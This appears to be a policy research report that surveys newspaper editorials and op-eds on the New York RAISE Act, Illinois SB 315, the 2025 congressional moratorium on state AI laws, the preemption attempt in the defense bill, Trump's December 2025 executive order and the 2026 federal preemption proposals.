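Supporters of the original bill thought the replacement would achieve very little. Large developers already had to follow SB 53 in California, so a copy of it in New York would mainly let a second attorney general punish violations. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". Another complained that SB 53, meant as a minimum for AI regulation, would become the maximum.

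Phillips-Robins and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, considered the RAISE Act's similarity to SB 53 its main achievement. New York had copied many of California's definitions and much of its text, so a developer could prepare for both laws at once. Both laws also let the state accept a federal rule as equivalent to its own, and a company could then comply by following the federal rule. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded that states had not passed the many conflicting frontier AI laws that supporters of federal preemption feared.

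These two assessments are compatible. A near-copy of SB 53 adds little to companies' costs because it requires little that is new. Whether Hochul improved the bill depends on how much safety the release ban and the earlier incident reports would have added, and nobody had tested either in practice.

Hochul's reasons are less clear. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that she gave no public explanation for moving toward SB 53, and guessed that she did so because its text seemed less likely to provoke the industry. But she complained in her approval memorandum that the bill lacked specificity, and when she signed it, she said that New York and California now had "a unified benchmark", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. The second remark is a reason to copy California, though she made it only after the negotiations had ended.

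Dayen emphasized money. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, and the trade group Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Tech:NYC had also said it wanted the act to be more like California's law. But according to Lapowsky, a fundraiser held by the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, also brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the original wording and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. The donations are consistent with Dayen's account but do not prove it.

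By the time Hochul signed the act on December 19, the sponsors had recovered part of what she had removed. They had restored the 72-hour deadline, raised the fine for repeat violations and secured a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The approval message quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also included a concession to developers, who may explain in an incident report the limits of what they know if someone unconnected with them has modified the model. This matters most for open models, whose developers may have no contact with the people who alter them.

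Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that the final RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, adds no protection for whistleblowers inside AI companies, probably because New York's existing law may already cover them. They also faulted both laws for not setting out how officials should analyze the reports they receive.

### No known editorial on either version

Searches found no board that preferred the original RAISE Act to Hochul's version, or the reverse. In December, a board had about ten days to choose between them, and the first reports of the redline relied on anonymous people who had seen it. A careful board might have declined to judge a text it could not read. That does not explain the lack of editorials in the previous six months, when the bill was public and both sides were lobbying the governor.

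Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow* (2025) appeared on December 4, five days before Hochul sent her redline. The editorial began with the industry's success, citing about $150 billion in private investment and a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add $7 trillion to the world economy over a decade. The Bloomberg board then asked whether it was wise to put "50 different US statehouses in charge" of regulating AI, noting that state lawmakers had introduced some 600 AI-related bills in 2024.

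The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because most bills never become law and state AI bills cover many subjects besides catastrophic harm. By early 2026, two states had passed nearly identical laws on frontier models. Bloomberg's complaint would be stronger if it were about AI regulation as a whole, where states have considered very different rules on subjects such as discrimination and child safety.

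The opening of Bloomberg's editorial does not mention SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and a preference for one rule book does not settle which version of the RAISE Act was better. Hochul's rewrite should please a board that wants consistency, because it made New York's rules more like California's, but it also added a second state regulator, which conflicts with leaving the subject to Washington. No Bloomberg editorial on SB 1047 has turned up, so there is no earlier position to compare with this one.

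### Guest articles in New York and Illinois papers

Several newspapers published opinion articles on the laws, and readers could easily mistake these for editorials. On November 14, 2025, the Buffalo News ran an article supporting the RAISE Act under the heading "Another Voice". Its writers were the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, and Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, a union.

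Bores and Spence (2025), in *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, compared the bill to building codes, which make construction safe without stopping it. They warned that government had acted too late on financial markets, data privacy and social media. The Los Angeles Times board had made the same point about social media when it endorsed SB 1047.

The Buffalo News described the bill in surprisingly mild terms, telling readers that it would make companies follow clear safety protocols, report problems quickly and give officials the information they needed. It did not mention the release ban or the fines of up to $30 million. Most of its description would also fit the law that Hochul eventually signed, so readers would have learned little about the provisions she was about to remove.

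New York papers also published opponents of the RAISE Act. The Albany Times Union ran Marc Alessi's commentary *New York needs balance in AI – and RAISE ain’t it*, which the Long Island business site Innovate LI later carried. Alessi argued that the act would create new liabilities for startups and new costs for small and medium-sized businesses that used AI. He treated the act as a descendant of SB 1047 and urged Hochul to veto it, as Newsom had done with that bill.

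Alessi was right about the bill's origins, but his warning about small businesses mostly did not apply to it. Its main duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. That could include a well-funded startup, but not an ordinary business that bought access to someone else's model. Such a business might still have paid more for access if developers had passed on the cost of complying.

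Associate professor Miller made a broader case against the bill in the amNewYork piece *AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law*. He wanted "clear, consistent, pro-growth policies" and protection for open-source research, and he thought existing laws already covered many of the harms that worried legislators. The point about existing laws is stronger for fraud or defective products than for catastrophic harm, because a lawsuit after a biological attack comes too late to prevent the deaths.

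Alessi and Miller both wrote about the act before Hochul rewrote it, so their articles don't show what they, or anyone who agreed with them, thought of the final law.

In Illinois, the guest article came from OpenAI, which SB 315 regulates. The week that Pritzker signed the law, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, praised it warmly in the suburban Chicago Daily Herald article *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*. The headline reads like an editorial's, and her name and job appear at the end, so a reader who stopped early could have mistaken her opinion for the newspaper's.

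O'Leary singled out the annual audits. She approved of the rules that auditors must have technical expertise, no financial conflict of interest and no pay that depends on the result. She called the spread of similar laws from state to state "reverse federalism" and hoped it would lead to a single federal framework.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required audits, and had warned California lawmakers about SB 53. Its praise for SB 315, the Illinois law, is the clearest change of tone among the opinion articles on these laws, though it came from a company, not an editorial board. The praise does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had changed its mind about SB 1047, because the Illinois law has no release ban and no general duty to prevent catastrophic harm, and by 2026 the company could also present state laws as a step toward the national rules it wanted.

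### Did the laws draw fewer editorials than SB 1047?

Known editorials fell from four on SB 1047 or its veto to none on the three laws that followed. Part of that decline may be real. SB 1047 was a new kind of bill, and Newsom's decision on it was in doubt for a month. The later laws required less of companies and caused less conflict, and an editorial board has little reason to campaign for a bill that hardly any legislator opposes. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously.

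Illinois legislators dealt with one form of the patchwork problem themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that SB 315 overrides local AI regulation, so Chicago and other cities cannot add their own rules.

However, a lack of conflict doesn't explain New York well. The RAISE Act as passed was as demanding as SB 1047 in some respects, the industry campaigned hard against it, and the governor took six months to decide. The bill had nearly everything that made SB 1047 a good subject for an editorial. It would be surprising if no New York paper wrote one, and it seems at least as likely that some did and the searches missed them.

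Three of the four 2024 editorials are known only because other writers quoted or mentioned them. An editorial on SB 53 that drew no reply would not have been found this way, and a less controversial law would have drawn fewer replies. This is another reason the count could have fallen even if boards wrote about the later laws just as often.

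## What did editorial boards say when Congress tried to bar state AI laws in 2025?

The two known newspaper editorials on the moratorium opposed it. The Seattle Times' *US Senate should strike AI regulation ban from budget bill* (2025) was entirely about the moratorium, while the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette objected to it in a longer editorial on the dangers of AI. In December 2025, just after Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill, Bloomberg's board called for a single set of rules. The Daily World's *States wise to urge cautious approach to AI* (2025), published the same month, defended state laws, but it is unsigned and may not be an editorial.

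Searches found no editorial that clearly wanted Congress to bar state laws without setting a federal standard.

| Newspaper | Date | Attempt in Congress | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Seattle Times | By June 24, 2025 | Moratorium | States should be free to legislate, at least while Congress does little |
| Pittsburgh Post-Gazette | After the House vote of May 22, 2025 | Moratorium | States should be free to test policies that the country might later adopt |
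| Bloomberg | December 4, 2025 | Defense bill, just after the attempt failed | One rule book; unclear whether a federal standard had to come first |
| The Daily World (may not be an editorial) | December 9, 2025 | Defense bill | States should act while Congress does not |
| Wall Street Journal, Washington Post, Boston Globe, Orange County Register, Dallas Morning News | None found | | Unknown |
| New York Times, Los Angeles Times, Minnesota Star Tribune, Houston Chronicle, Salt Lake Tribune, Deseret News, other New York papers | Not searched by name | | Unknown |

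The searches for the Journal, the Post, the Globe, the Register and the Morning News returned no pages from those papers' own websites, so they provide almost no evidence about what the boards published.

### What the moratorium would have forbidden

The House narrowly passed President Trump's tax and budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on May 22, 2025. One sentence in the 1,118-page bill, quoted in a Deseret News (2025) op-ed, would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. States could still have passed AI laws and kept their existing ones, but they could not have enforced them until the ban expired.

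The House ban exempted "generally applicable" laws, according to Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation*, so a state could presumably have used its ordinary fraud law against someone who committed fraud with AI. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez 2025), a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, described a narrow exception for criminal laws. States could also have kept laws that "facilitate" AI, but not those that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" it.

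Alvarez thought that this line would be nearly impossible to apply, and that the definitions were broad enough to cover almost any computational tool. Private companies could have sued to enforce the ban, so a state whose law might be covered risked years of litigation. Supporters and opponents disagreed about how far the ban reached, but it almost certainly covered laws on frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both still bills in May 2025, apply to AI developers, so the moratorium would have left them unenforceable until 2035.

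The ban would also have set no federal rules to replace the state laws, and it would have run for ten years whether or not Congress wrote any. Brennan Center's *Congress Shouldn’t Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025) objected that Congress had no plan to replace the state rules. Supporters, including the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that a pause would keep the law consistent and give Congress time to write a national framework, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025).

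The lack of federal rules may also have made the moratorium unconstitutional. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) based this argument on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. The Court ruled that the law gave orders to the states without regulating private conduct. Congress can forbid states to regulate airline fares and routes because federal law gives airlines a right to set their own, but the moratorium's text gave AI companies no such right.

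A defender of the ban could reply that companies would in effect have gained a right to operate without state AI rules. Just Security answered that the Court requires more than a right that is a side effect of a ban on states, since otherwise Congress could frame almost any order to the states this way. Even if the argument is correct, it would not stop Congress from overriding state laws with a federal safety standard. Neither the Seattle nor the Pittsburgh board raised the constitutional question.

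### The broadband condition and the Senate vote

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority but requires its provisions to concern the budget. A ban on state AI laws had no obvious connection with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, linked it to Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), a $42.5 billion federal program for extending internet service.

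According to Alvarez, Cruz's original text mentioned the program only in passing and would have applied to every state, including those that refused the new money. It also dropped the House's exception for criminal laws. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether a provision fits the budget rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to the funding.

The amount of money a state would have risked was still in dispute. The bill added $500 million to the broadband program, but Alvarez thought the revised text probably put the whole $42.5 billion at stake. The amount could have mattered in court as well as to state budgets. Just Security accepted that Congress may attach conditions to federal money if they are not coercive, and a state can more easily turn down a share of $500 million than give up its entire broadband grant.

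Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the ban's main critics, negotiated a compromise with Cruz in late June. It cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on subjects including unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety and child sexual abuse material. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* welcomed the compromise.

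Blackburn soon turned against her own compromise. She said it could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress had to pass federal privacy and child safety laws before it blocked state ones. Creators were a particular concern in her state, Tennessee, which in 2024 had passed the first law protecting musicians from unauthorized AI copies of their voices.

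Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. Blackburn had sponsored the amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Cantwell had also objected to using a budget procedure to make policy, in remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

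The vote probably overstates how strongly senators opposed limiting state AI laws. Loesel (2025), in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*, concluded that a similar proposal would have no chance as a separate bill. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, was more cautious and blamed its defeat on poor drafting and the budget rules, not on near-unanimous opposition to such limits. Republican leaders' decision to try again less than five months later fits her explanation better.

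### The Seattle and Pittsburgh editorials

The Daily Item in Lynn, Massachusetts, reprinted the Seattle Times editorial on June 24, 2025, so the editorial predates the five-year compromise. The Butler Eagle in Pennsylvania also reprinted it, as *U.S. Senate should strike AI regulation ban from budget bill*, so the three papers count as one position.

The Seattle Times board wrote mainly about what Washington State would lose. It cited a 2023 law that requires campaigns to disclose when they use AI to alter images of a candidate, a 2024 law against fabricated sexual images of minors, and a new law against deceptive digital copies of a person's face or voice. It also warned about money from a broadband program that had allocated $1.2 billion to Washington, where 214,000 residents had inadequate service.

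These were good examples to use against the Senate text. The House version exempted criminal laws, which might have preserved Washington's law on images of minors, but Cruz had removed that exemption. The later compromise would have restored some of this protection by exempting laws on child sexual abuse material. That might have satisfied a board concerned only with that law, but the Seattle board also argued more generally that states "have a duty to protect residents and their identities" while the industry develops rapidly. A shorter ban with more exceptions would not have met that objection.

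The editorial did not mention frontier models or catastrophic harm. It came closest when it quoted Cindy Ryu, the state representative who sponsored the law on digital copies, as saying that companies shouldn't want legislators to wait "until someone dies because of a lack of AI regulation". The board's opposition to the moratorium is therefore no evidence that it would have supported SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though it did want states to be free to pass such laws.

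The board also did not answer the argument that AI rules should be consistent nationwide. It quoted Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, who said that if the federal government was "taking a back seat on AI", it should not stop states from protecting people. Brown was one of 40 attorneys general who had written to Congress against the ban, according to his office. Because his objection assumed federal inaction, it leaves open what the board would think if Congress passed strong rules of its own.

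The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette understood "the annoyance that a patchwork regulatory environment would cause" to AI companies, but thought that "completely neutering states is not the answer". It valued states as places to test policies on a small scale before the country adopted them, especially for a new technology. This is a reason to let states act first, and is compatible with a national law later. The board did not say whether such a law should replace state laws or only set a minimum standard.

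The Pittsburgh board was also much more worried about AI than the Seattle board appeared to be. It thought the dangers were likely to outweigh the benefits, and asked for strict safety standards and "generous use of government regulatory power". It endorsed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Like the Los Angeles Times board in 2024, it treated AI researchers' warnings as a reason to regulate.

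But most of the editorial was about other problems. The board objected that AI companies trained their models on the work of writers they had not paid. It feared that students would stop thinking for themselves and that AI's demand for electricity would force greater use of fossil fuels. It also wanted Pittsburgh to become a center of the AI industry, and called on local AI leaders to make binding commitments on safety and ethics. The board evidently saw no conflict between strict regulation and local growth, but it didn't explain how companies would choose between Pittsburgh and a place with weaker rules.

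The editorial recommended giving a Duquesne University center for ethics in science and technology a part in the region's AI plans, and disclosed that Brandon McGinley, the editorial page editor, was on the center's advisory board. That connection has no obvious bearing on the moratorium.

Two national newspapers published guest articles against the ban. In The Washington Post, *A dangerous plan to win the AI race is circulating* argued that state laws were imperfect but had protected consumers when the federal government did not. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year freeze was far too long for a technology that could change the world in two. Ars Technica reported on Amodei's article (Edwards, 2025, *In 10 years, all bets are off*).

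### The attempt to use the defense bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so lawmakers are tempted to attach proposals that might fail on their own. By November 17, 2025, House Republican leaders were considering using the bill to override state AI laws. The next day Trump asked Congress for a federal AI standard and suggested putting it in the defense bill. He complained in a social media post that "overregulation by the States" threatened economic growth, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

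Trump's request for a federal standard sounded different from the moratorium, but nobody outside the negotiations could check whether it was. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that Republicans had begun a last-minute attempt to insert the provision on November 20 without publishing its text. It thought the haste might mean that the provision would resemble the earlier moratorium. An editorial board writing that month could not have known whether a federal safety standard would replace the state laws that the provision blocked.

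The defense bill did not have to meet the budget rules, so the measure's sponsors did not need the broadband condition. They would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some Democrats, but they first failed to win over enough of their own party. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that supporters were "looking at other places" for the measure. Other Republicans had opposed including it in the defense bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025). State laws on frontier models were a major target of the wider campaign. Bloomberg (2025) reported that technology companies had concentrated their lobbying on measures in New York and California.

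Bloomberg's call for a single rule book appeared two days after Scalise's announcement, too late to affect the defense bill. The phrase suggests that the board wanted national rules, which the moratorium alone would not have provided. But the opening of the editorial on Bloomberg Law does not make clear whether Congress should write those rules before barring state laws or could write them later, so it would be wrong to count the editorial as support for a ban without a standard.

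The Daily World, in Aberdeen, Washington, published its article on December 9. The article has no byline and takes a position as an editorial would, but its text has no "editorial" label. It also says Trump was still seeking the defense-bill provision, though Scalise had given up on it a week earlier. The paper may have been reprinting an older editorial from elsewhere, as the papers in Lynn and Butler had done.

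The editorial accepted more of the case for national rules than the Seattle board had. It called differing laws in 50 states "neither productive nor efficient", but said that Congress was reluctant to agree on anything and that having no regulation would be unsafe. On this view, states should legislate because Congress has failed to. The Los Angeles Times board had likewise defended SB 1047 as a backstop until federal rules arrived. A federal law with real safeguards would remove much of this reason for state laws, while banning state laws without adding safeguards would make the problem worse.

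The article noted that 36 attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the new attempt. It quoted one of them, Raúl Labrador, an Idaho Republican, as saying he would never support the federal government telling a state how it could protect its citizens "within the framework of the Constitution". His objection would apply even if Congress offered a federal standard in exchange.

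### Did conservative editorial pages split as Republican politicians did?

Republican politicians were openly divided. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* says Cruz wanted to spare companies a confusing mixture of state laws and help the United States compete with China. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that Congress should set the rules for interstate commerce. But 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri spoke against the attempt to bar state AI laws through the defense bill in an interview reported by The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative outlet, and worried about what AI would do to blue-collar workers.

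The critics disagreed about federal power. Blackburn would have let Congress override states once it had passed certain protections, while Labrador defended state authority on principle. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that Republican opponents in the Senate worried about states' rights as well as deepfakes and jobs. Some of these senators might therefore accept a strong federal law that Labrador would reject.

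Conservative writers were divided too. The American Spectator, the magazine that had published Greenhut's praise for Newsom's veto, ran articles on both sides. *The Big Beautiful Bill’s Moratorium on AI Regulation Is Dangerous* warned about the moratorium's effects on children and communities. *Don’t Let California Write America’s AI Laws*, published after the moratorium failed, argued that Congress should prevent "a patchwork of reckless rules" from weakening the country against its competitors.

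In heavily Republican Utah, the op-ed in Deseret News relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. Its author, a co-editor of *The Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*, said the ban would endanger Utah's protections for people who use mental health chatbots and its age checks for pornography sites and app stores. The chatbot law is the better example, because the age checks do not regulate AI itself. The author replied "Tough" to companies that complained of a patchwork of state laws, and suggested that their complaints might finally push Congress to act.

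None of these articles is a newspaper editorial, and the known editorials don't show a similar split. The Post-Gazette defended the role of the states, as Republican critics of the ban did, but it also wanted generous use of regulatory power, which went well beyond states' rights. Bloomberg worried about 50 sets of rules, much as Moreno did. The Wall Street Journal and the Orange County Register would be better tests, since both have long favored free markets and limited federal government, and the moratorium put those principles in conflict. No editorial from either paper on the 2025 attempts has turned up.

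## How did boards respond to the executive order and the federal proposals of 2026?

The only known newspaper editorial on President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, is the Denver Gazette's *A presidential reprieve from Colorado’s bungled AI law*, which welcomed the order as a way for Colorado to escape its own AI law. That law concerns discrimination, not catastrophic harm. The only other confirmed editorial on federal AI policy in the following year is the Charleston City Paper's *Congress must step up to regulate AI* (2026). Searches found no editorial on the Great American AI Act or Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, two of the 2026 proposals from members of Congress.

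| Newspaper | Date | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver Gazette | The week after the order | The order | Colorado should scrap its law and leave regulation to Congress |
| Charleston City Paper | September 17, 2026 | Federal regulation | Congress should regulate AI; view of state laws unknown |
| The Vindicator (may not be an editorial) | September 2026 | Federal regulation | Unknown; opens with a warning about companies controlling their regulators |
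| Washington Post, Wall Street Journal | None found | | Unknown |
| New York Times, Bloomberg, Washington Examiner, New York Post, Chicago Tribune, California papers | Not searched by name for this period | | Unknown |

### What the order could do to state laws

Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of differing state rules. He argued in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that these differences were especially hard on startups and that some states' laws regulated companies beyond their borders. He also complained that states were making developers build ideological bias into their models. Colorado's was the only state law he singled out.

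The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal regulations or was otherwise unlawful. The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that the task force should challenge.

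States on the list would lose access to some of the money left in BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tied to the moratorium. The threat covered only "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building networks, so a state had less to lose than under Alvarez's reading of the revised moratorium.

Trump also told federal agencies to review their other discretionary grants and consider refusing them to states that passed conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law might still get a grant if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the money.

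None of these measures repealed a state law. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the Constitution gives the president no power to override state AI rules by executive order, and that Congress had not delegated that power to him. A state law stays in force until a court blocks it, valid federal law overrides it, or the state gives it up. The Brennan Center thought the order was meant to intimidate states into giving up their laws.

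The task force's main constitutional argument looked weak against frontier laws. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, courts have inferred that states may not favor their own businesses over those of other states. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, apparently analyzing a draft of the order that leaked in November, wrote that a law that burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones would probably fail. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead select developers by computing power and revenue. LawAI predicted that the best-known state frontier laws would survive such challenges, but said the task force might defeat some other state law.

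Two less prominent parts of the order threatened frontier laws more directly. The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, also had to begin considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly disclosure laws, so either measure could have affected them, though the federal standard could have done so only if the commission had the legal authority to adopt it.

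The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs". The requirement was a response to laws like Colorado's. Requiring a developer to publish a safety plan doesn't change its model's answers.

Finally, Trump told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. Frontier safety was not on the list, although the advisers could add other topics. The exemptions applied only to the bill, so they did not protect a child safety law from the task force or the funding conditions.

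The order was therefore closer to the moratorium than its talk of a national standard suggested. It called for a standard later but began pressuring states immediately. *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made this objection the day after Trump signed the order. Trump had argued in the order that the most excessive state laws could stifle innovation before Congress acted.

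### The Denver Gazette and Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 law covers "algorithmic discrimination", in which an automated system treats people unfairly because of a characteristic such as race or age, for instance in hiring or lending. It does not cover biological attacks or runaway models, and it affects many more companies than a frontier law does. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, warned that it would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", as quoted in Adam Thierer's testimony for the hearing "AI at a Crossroads".

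The Denver Gazette board emphasized the agreement between Polis and Trump. Both thought that AI rules should ideally come from Washington, and Polis had regretted the Colorado law since signing it. The board suspected that he had been hoping for "just such an exit". The board was right about his general view. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, told a congressional hearing that Polis had asked Congress to override state AI laws, including Colorado's, but this doesn't establish that Polis approved of overriding them by executive order.

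Much of the editorial was about the law's likely cost. The board wrote that the law set "unattainable standards" and would drive AI developers to other states. As evidence, it quoted an analysis by Colorado's Common Sense Institute, which found that the law "could impose severe economic costs on the state". The board gave no figures and did not say which standards companies would be unable to meet.

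The board called legislators "'equity'-obsessed" and their fear of discrimination "overwrought". It did not consider whether automated systems had treated people unfairly, or whether existing discrimination law already protected them. The second point would have helped its case, because a new law is harder to justify if an old one already covers the harm.

The board also accepted Trump's warning that a "crazy quilt" of state rules could stifle American AI while China surged ahead, but it counted only four states with their own rules so far. Four different laws can still be a nuisance for a company that operates nationally, though the board didn't identify any conflict between them.

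The editorial described the order inconsistently. Early on, the board wrote that Trump was "blocking states from mandating their own regulations", which he had no power to do. Later it correctly described the task force, the Commerce Department's list and the funding threat, and admitted that Colorado might not heed the order. So "reprieve" was too strong a word. Legislators had already delayed the law until June 2026, and the order did not delay it further. The board seems to have understood this, because it ended by asking Polis to press the legislature to scrap the law when it met in January.

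The Gazette's board, like the Los Angeles Times board in 2024, used the word "ideally" in saying that Washington should take the lead, but the two boards drew opposite conclusions. The Los Angeles Times board wanted a state law until Congress acted. The Gazette's board wanted Colorado's law "on permanent hold pending a federal regulatory framework", and hoped that Congress would regulate lightly. This would have left Colorado with neither its own law nor a federal one in effect until Congress acted.

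The Gazette's position is consistent, since a board that expects a law to do more harm than good will not mind such a gap. The position is harder to apply to frontier models. The preference for national rules would also count against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but the complaint about unattainable standards mostly wouldn't, because those laws let companies choose their own safety methods. The editorial mentioned neither law, nor catastrophic harm, so it is not evidence that the Gazette opposed either law.

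The Gazette's board also addressed the conflict between free markets and states' rights that had divided Republicans over the moratorium. It wrote that "nobody likes federal meddling" in principle, but that it was justifiable when it restrained meddling by a state government. Labrador, the Idaho attorney general, had taken nearly the opposite view that month. The board's case for federal power depends on how bad the state law is, so that case would not necessarily justify overriding every state AI law.

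The dispute over the Colorado law continued. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 explainer on the little-known website Addicting Info, refers to a court fight over the law. Searches did not reveal who had sued or the status of the case.

### Signed reactions to the order

Several publications ran strong opinions about the order, but those collected in The Week's *Trump vs. states* were by named writers, not editorial boards. They are easy to mistake for editorials because the digest introduces each writer with the publication's name.

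In the New York Post, Michael Solon supported Trump's aim but called the order a "jerry-rigged solution at best", because the Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to regulate interstate commerce. Solon also attacked California, saying it required all AI models to meet the state's ideas of safety and equity or face a $1 million fine. If he meant SB 53, which has fines of up to that amount, he described it poorly, because it is a disclosure law for the largest models.

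Bloomberg is the best example of why columns have to be kept separate from editorials. On December 4, its editorial board doubted the wisdom of letting 50 statehouses regulate AI. About two weeks later, the Bloomberg writer Dave Lee described Trump's policy as "Silicon Valley First" and argued that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and other wealthy investors wanted regulation moved to Washington because they expected Congress to do nothing. A reader who took both as Bloomberg's position would conclude that it had reversed itself within weeks.

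Lee's suspicion is also a fair challenge to the Bloomberg board, whose case for a single set of rules is much weaker if nobody writes them. No later editorial in which the board answers it has turned up.

Other writers in the digest defended state laws on conservative or security grounds. Valerie Hudson, in the Deseret News, thought voters in Republican states remembered what unregulated social media had done to their children. Chuck Hagel, a former defense secretary, argued in The Atlantic that state laws against deepfakes and AI-driven scams made the country harder for China to attack. Most of these arguments concerned much smaller harms than those that SB 53 and the RAISE Act address.

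In the following months the administration also lobbied state politicians directly. National Review's *Trump Is Correct*, a signed article from April 2026, cited a Wall Street Journal news report that the White House had campaigned against AI bills in at least six Republican-led states. Some of the bills were similar to SB 53 in that they would have imposed transparency requirements or safety guardrails on model developers. The writer approved of the campaign.

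### What the 2026 proposals would do to frontier laws

| Proposal | Date | Likely effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | December 2025 | No direct effect; lawsuits, funding conditions and a possible federal disclosure standard |
| White House recommendation to Congress | By April 2026 | Congress would override laws that it considered better left to the federal government |
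| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | June 2026 | A federal framework would replace them |
| Cantwell's framework | By October 2026 | Not established |

This report's only source for the White House's recommendation is an April 2026 op-ed carried by ArcaMax, which quotes what appears to be the administration's text. Under the recommendation, states were not to govern "areas better suited to the Federal Government" or act against the national strategy for "global AI dominance". These phrases are vague enough to cover almost any AI law, but frontier laws are an obvious target because they regulate how companies develop models used nationwide.

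The op-ed urged Congress to concentrate on that subject and pass a law on model development in 2026. Under this proposal, states would still have considerable freedom. They could, for example, regulate AI's effect on insurance rates and prosecute fraud committed with AI under ordinary fraud laws. This preemption would be narrower than the moratorium, but it is hardly a compromise for supporters of SB 53, because it would remove that kind of law.

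In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national framework for AI and override state laws. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) of the technology policy group TechFreedom described the draft as the latest in a series of attempts at preemption. Jung argued that preemption would need support from both parties even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

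The draft had sponsors from both parties. The Washington Examiner's news report *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI that first appeared in Lawfare, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far. But Bullock thought its preemption of state AI laws was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written, and wanted Congress to fix it rather than abandon it.

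The effects of preemption depend heavily on its breadth. If a federal law replaced only SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 with similar or stronger rules, the public would lose little protection from catastrophic harm, and companies would have one regulator instead of three. A federal law that also removed state rules on subjects it did not regulate would leave gaps. Someone could reasonably support the first kind of law and oppose the second.

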